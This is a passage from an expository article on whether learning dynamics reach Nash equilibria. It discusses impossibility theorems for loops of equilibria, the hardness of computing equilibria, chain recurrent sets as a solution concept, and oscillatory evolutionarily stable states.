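The result depends on players not knowing each other's payoffs, so making them cleverer within the same limits doesn't help. If everyone knows all the payoffs, they can move directly towards the equilibrium. Uncoupled rules can also succeed in restricted families of games, such as zero-sum games, where each player can work out the other's payoffs from their own.

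Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players following uncoupled rules, who experiment at random and remember the last two periods, can almost surely reach an equilibrium in which no one randomises, if one exists. Other uncoupled rules lead to correlated equilibria, in which players condition their choices on related signals and no player gains by departing from what its signal recommends.

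### Equilibria that form a loop

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the restriction on information. Players may use everyone's payoffs in any way, as long as the rule by which they change their strategies is continuous, deterministic and without memory. The paper presents a two-player game, with three actions per player, in which no such rule has exactly the Nash equilibria as its long-run outcomes.

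The game's equilibria form a closed loop of six line segments in the space of mixed strategies, which has no holes. If all players were stably drawn to the loop, their motion would eventually squeeze the whole space into a thin ring around it. A ring has a hole, and continuous motion of this kind cannot create one, so players starting from some states never reach the loop.

The theorem depends on a strict definition of long-run outcomes. A state is chain recurrent if players who leave it can return with the help of arbitrarily small errors. Milionis and colleagues require the chain recurrent states to be exactly the Nash equilibria. Suppose players always head straight for one chosen equilibrium on the loop and stop at any equilibrium they meet. Each path then ends at an equilibrium, but small errors could carry players around the loop and then off it, back to where they started. The states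 along such a path are therefore chain recurrent, even though they are not equilibria.

For games with finitely many isolated equilibria, this straight-line rule meets even the strict definition. Games whose equilibria form a loop are rare, because tiny changes in payoffs usually break the loop into separate points. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis and colleagues, 2023) also proves an impossibility result for approximate equilibria, which covers more than rare cases. If we count every state from which no player can gain more than a small amount, the loop becomes a thick ring that survives small changes in payoffs. The proof works when that amount is at most about 0.09 and payoffs run from 0 to 1.

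A practical flaw of the straight-line rule is that players must already know an equilibrium to follow it. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) makes this flaw precise. For two-player games, a computer can quickly find any equilibrium on a given line, so if it could also quickly compute the direction in which the rule moves players, it could quickly find an equilibrium. But finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, which computer scientists believe has no generally fast method, so the direction is probably hard to compute too. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same obstacle applies to every rule that reaches equilibrium in all games. They proved it for the straight-line rule and obtained similar results for two other kinds of rule, but also showed that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle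 the general case.

Both theorems about loops of Nash equilibria concern games with finitely many actions. Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, carried the argument over to continuous strategies. A first-order equilibrium is a point where each player's gradient is zero, or points outwards at the end of an interval. Soleymani and colleagues constructed a zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs in which each player picks three numbers between 0 and 1. Player 1 earns

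x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₂ + ½|x − y|²,

and player 2 loses the same amount. Player 2 therefore wants to match player 1. When it does, the last term contributes nothing to player 1's gradient, which is then

(x₂ − x₃, x₁ + x₃ − 1, x₂ − x₁).

At (t, 0, 0), for example, the gradients are (0, t − 1, −t). The first is zero, and the other two are zero or negative, but the second and third coordinates are already at their minimum. The whole edge therefore consists of first-order equilibria. The same is true of five other edges of the cube, and the six together form a loop. The only other first-order equilibrium has both players at the centre of the cube.

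No continuous rule can leave every first-order equilibrium unchanged and also bring all starting points close to the loop of equilibria within a common time. If such a rule existed, we could shrink the loop to a point inside the space of both players' strategies and apply the rule to each stage. The loop would then shrink to a point while staying within a thin ring around its original position, which is impossible. The argument covers projected gradient steps, changing step sizes and many methods with memory. It also holds after small changes to the game if we again allow approximate equilibria.

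The theorem does not cover random or discontinuous rules, or rules that pick out one first-order equilibrium or keep moving around the loop. It also has little bearing on Nash equilibria in the usual sense. At (½, 0, 0), player 1 can gain ⅛ by moving its first number to 1, and smaller moves also help. Some player can gain in this way at every point on the loop and at the centre, so this game has no local Nash equilibrium without randomisation. The theorem is an obstacle to finding all the points where gradient methods may stop, and players would have good reason to leave many of them.

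These theorems rule out the general defence of equilibrium analysis that some sensible process will bring players to equilibrium whatever the game. They do not show that players in any particular market or population fail to reach it.

### Treating long-run behaviour as the solution

If players don't settle at an equilibrium, its payoffs may be a poor guide to what they earn. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which many drivers choose between routes whose delays rise with traffic. Suppose two identical roads each have a delay of xᵖ, where x is the share of drivers using the road. At equilibrium half the drivers use each road, and the delay is (½)ᵖ. If all the drivers keep switching together from one road to the other, the delay is always 1, which is 2ᵖ times as long, or 16 times when p = 4. Piliouras and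 colleagues prove that standard learning rules with large enough steps can produce average losses of this size, as well as chaotic motion, in which nearby starting points repeatedly separate. With small enough steps, the same rules approach equilibrium.

One response is to define the game's solution as the long-run behaviour of its dynamics. In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) propose the chain recurrent set as that solution. The set always exists for continuous motion on a bounded space that includes its boundary. A theorem Charles Conley published in 1978 shows that some quantity falls along every path outside the set, so players approach it from any starting point. *α-Rank* (2019), a method for ranking strategies in games with many players, also starts from the question of where the dynamics lead.

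The chain recurrent set can include too much to be useful. In a uniform population with a = −1 and b = 3, it consists of −10, 0 and 10, although almost every population leaves 0, so we still have to work out which parts of the set attract. In the earlier game where u₁ = x₁x₂ and u₂ = −x₁x₂, the players circle the origin at their starting distance. If we confine them to a disc, the chain recurrent set is the whole disc.

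### Extending the ESS to cycles

Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics*, instead widen the idea of evolutionary stability. Some populations keep cycling. In side-blotched lizards, for example, the most common throat colour changes over time. Comparing payoffs at a single moment is not very informative in such a population, because a type that does well now may do badly later in the cycle.

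Their oscillatory ESS is a cycle of population states with a fixed period. The test compares the cycle with a nearby path of states. At each moment, the cycle's current mix of strategies and the path's current mix are each matched against the path's average state over the preceding period. The cycle passes if its mix earns a higher payoff than the path's mix, on average over a full period. If the cycle shrinks to a single point, this becomes the ordinary ESS condition.

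Chakraborty and colleagues prove that under the replicator equation, any cycle that passes the test attracts nearby populations. They also found an attracting cycle that does not pass, so the converse is false. All the strategies in use earn the same payoff against the cycle's average state. When the cycle includes every strategy, that average is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the population never settles there.

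The new test loses much of the ESS's convenience because one first has to solve the replicator equation to find a cycle and its period. A path with the same period and average always ties with the cycle, so the strict inequality can hold only if we limit the comparison, for instance to neighbouring solutions of the replicator equation, as in the paper's numerical examples. The theory covers only games with finitely many strategies, and such a cycle can exist only if there are at least four. Chakraborty and colleagues leave chaotic populations as an open question.

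### The price of choosing a process

A dynamical analysis can show whether a population settles, which equilibrium it reaches and how long it takes, but only for the process the analyst has chosen. Even the choice between gradual movement and alternating jumps can reverse the answer, as in the example with coefficients 3 and −2.

The straight-line rule shows that a dynamical prediction means little without evidence for the process behind it. With a = −1 and b = 3, an analyst could make any of the two-player game's three equilibria attract every starting point by assuming that players head for it. The Sidney game's results depend less on such a free choice, because the replicator equation follows from simple assumptions about reproduction, but the analyst still needs to know whether those assumptions fit the animals in question.

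Convergence stability for a single trait, Leimar's stronger version for several traits, and Rosen's condition for separate players avoid much of this dependence, because each uses only the payoffs but covers a class of processes. If an equilibrium meets one of these conditions, a biologist or economist needs to know only that the real process belongs to the class that condition covers. If the equilibrium meets none of them, the outcome may depend on details such as relative speeds, correlations and step sizes, which they have to measure or assume.
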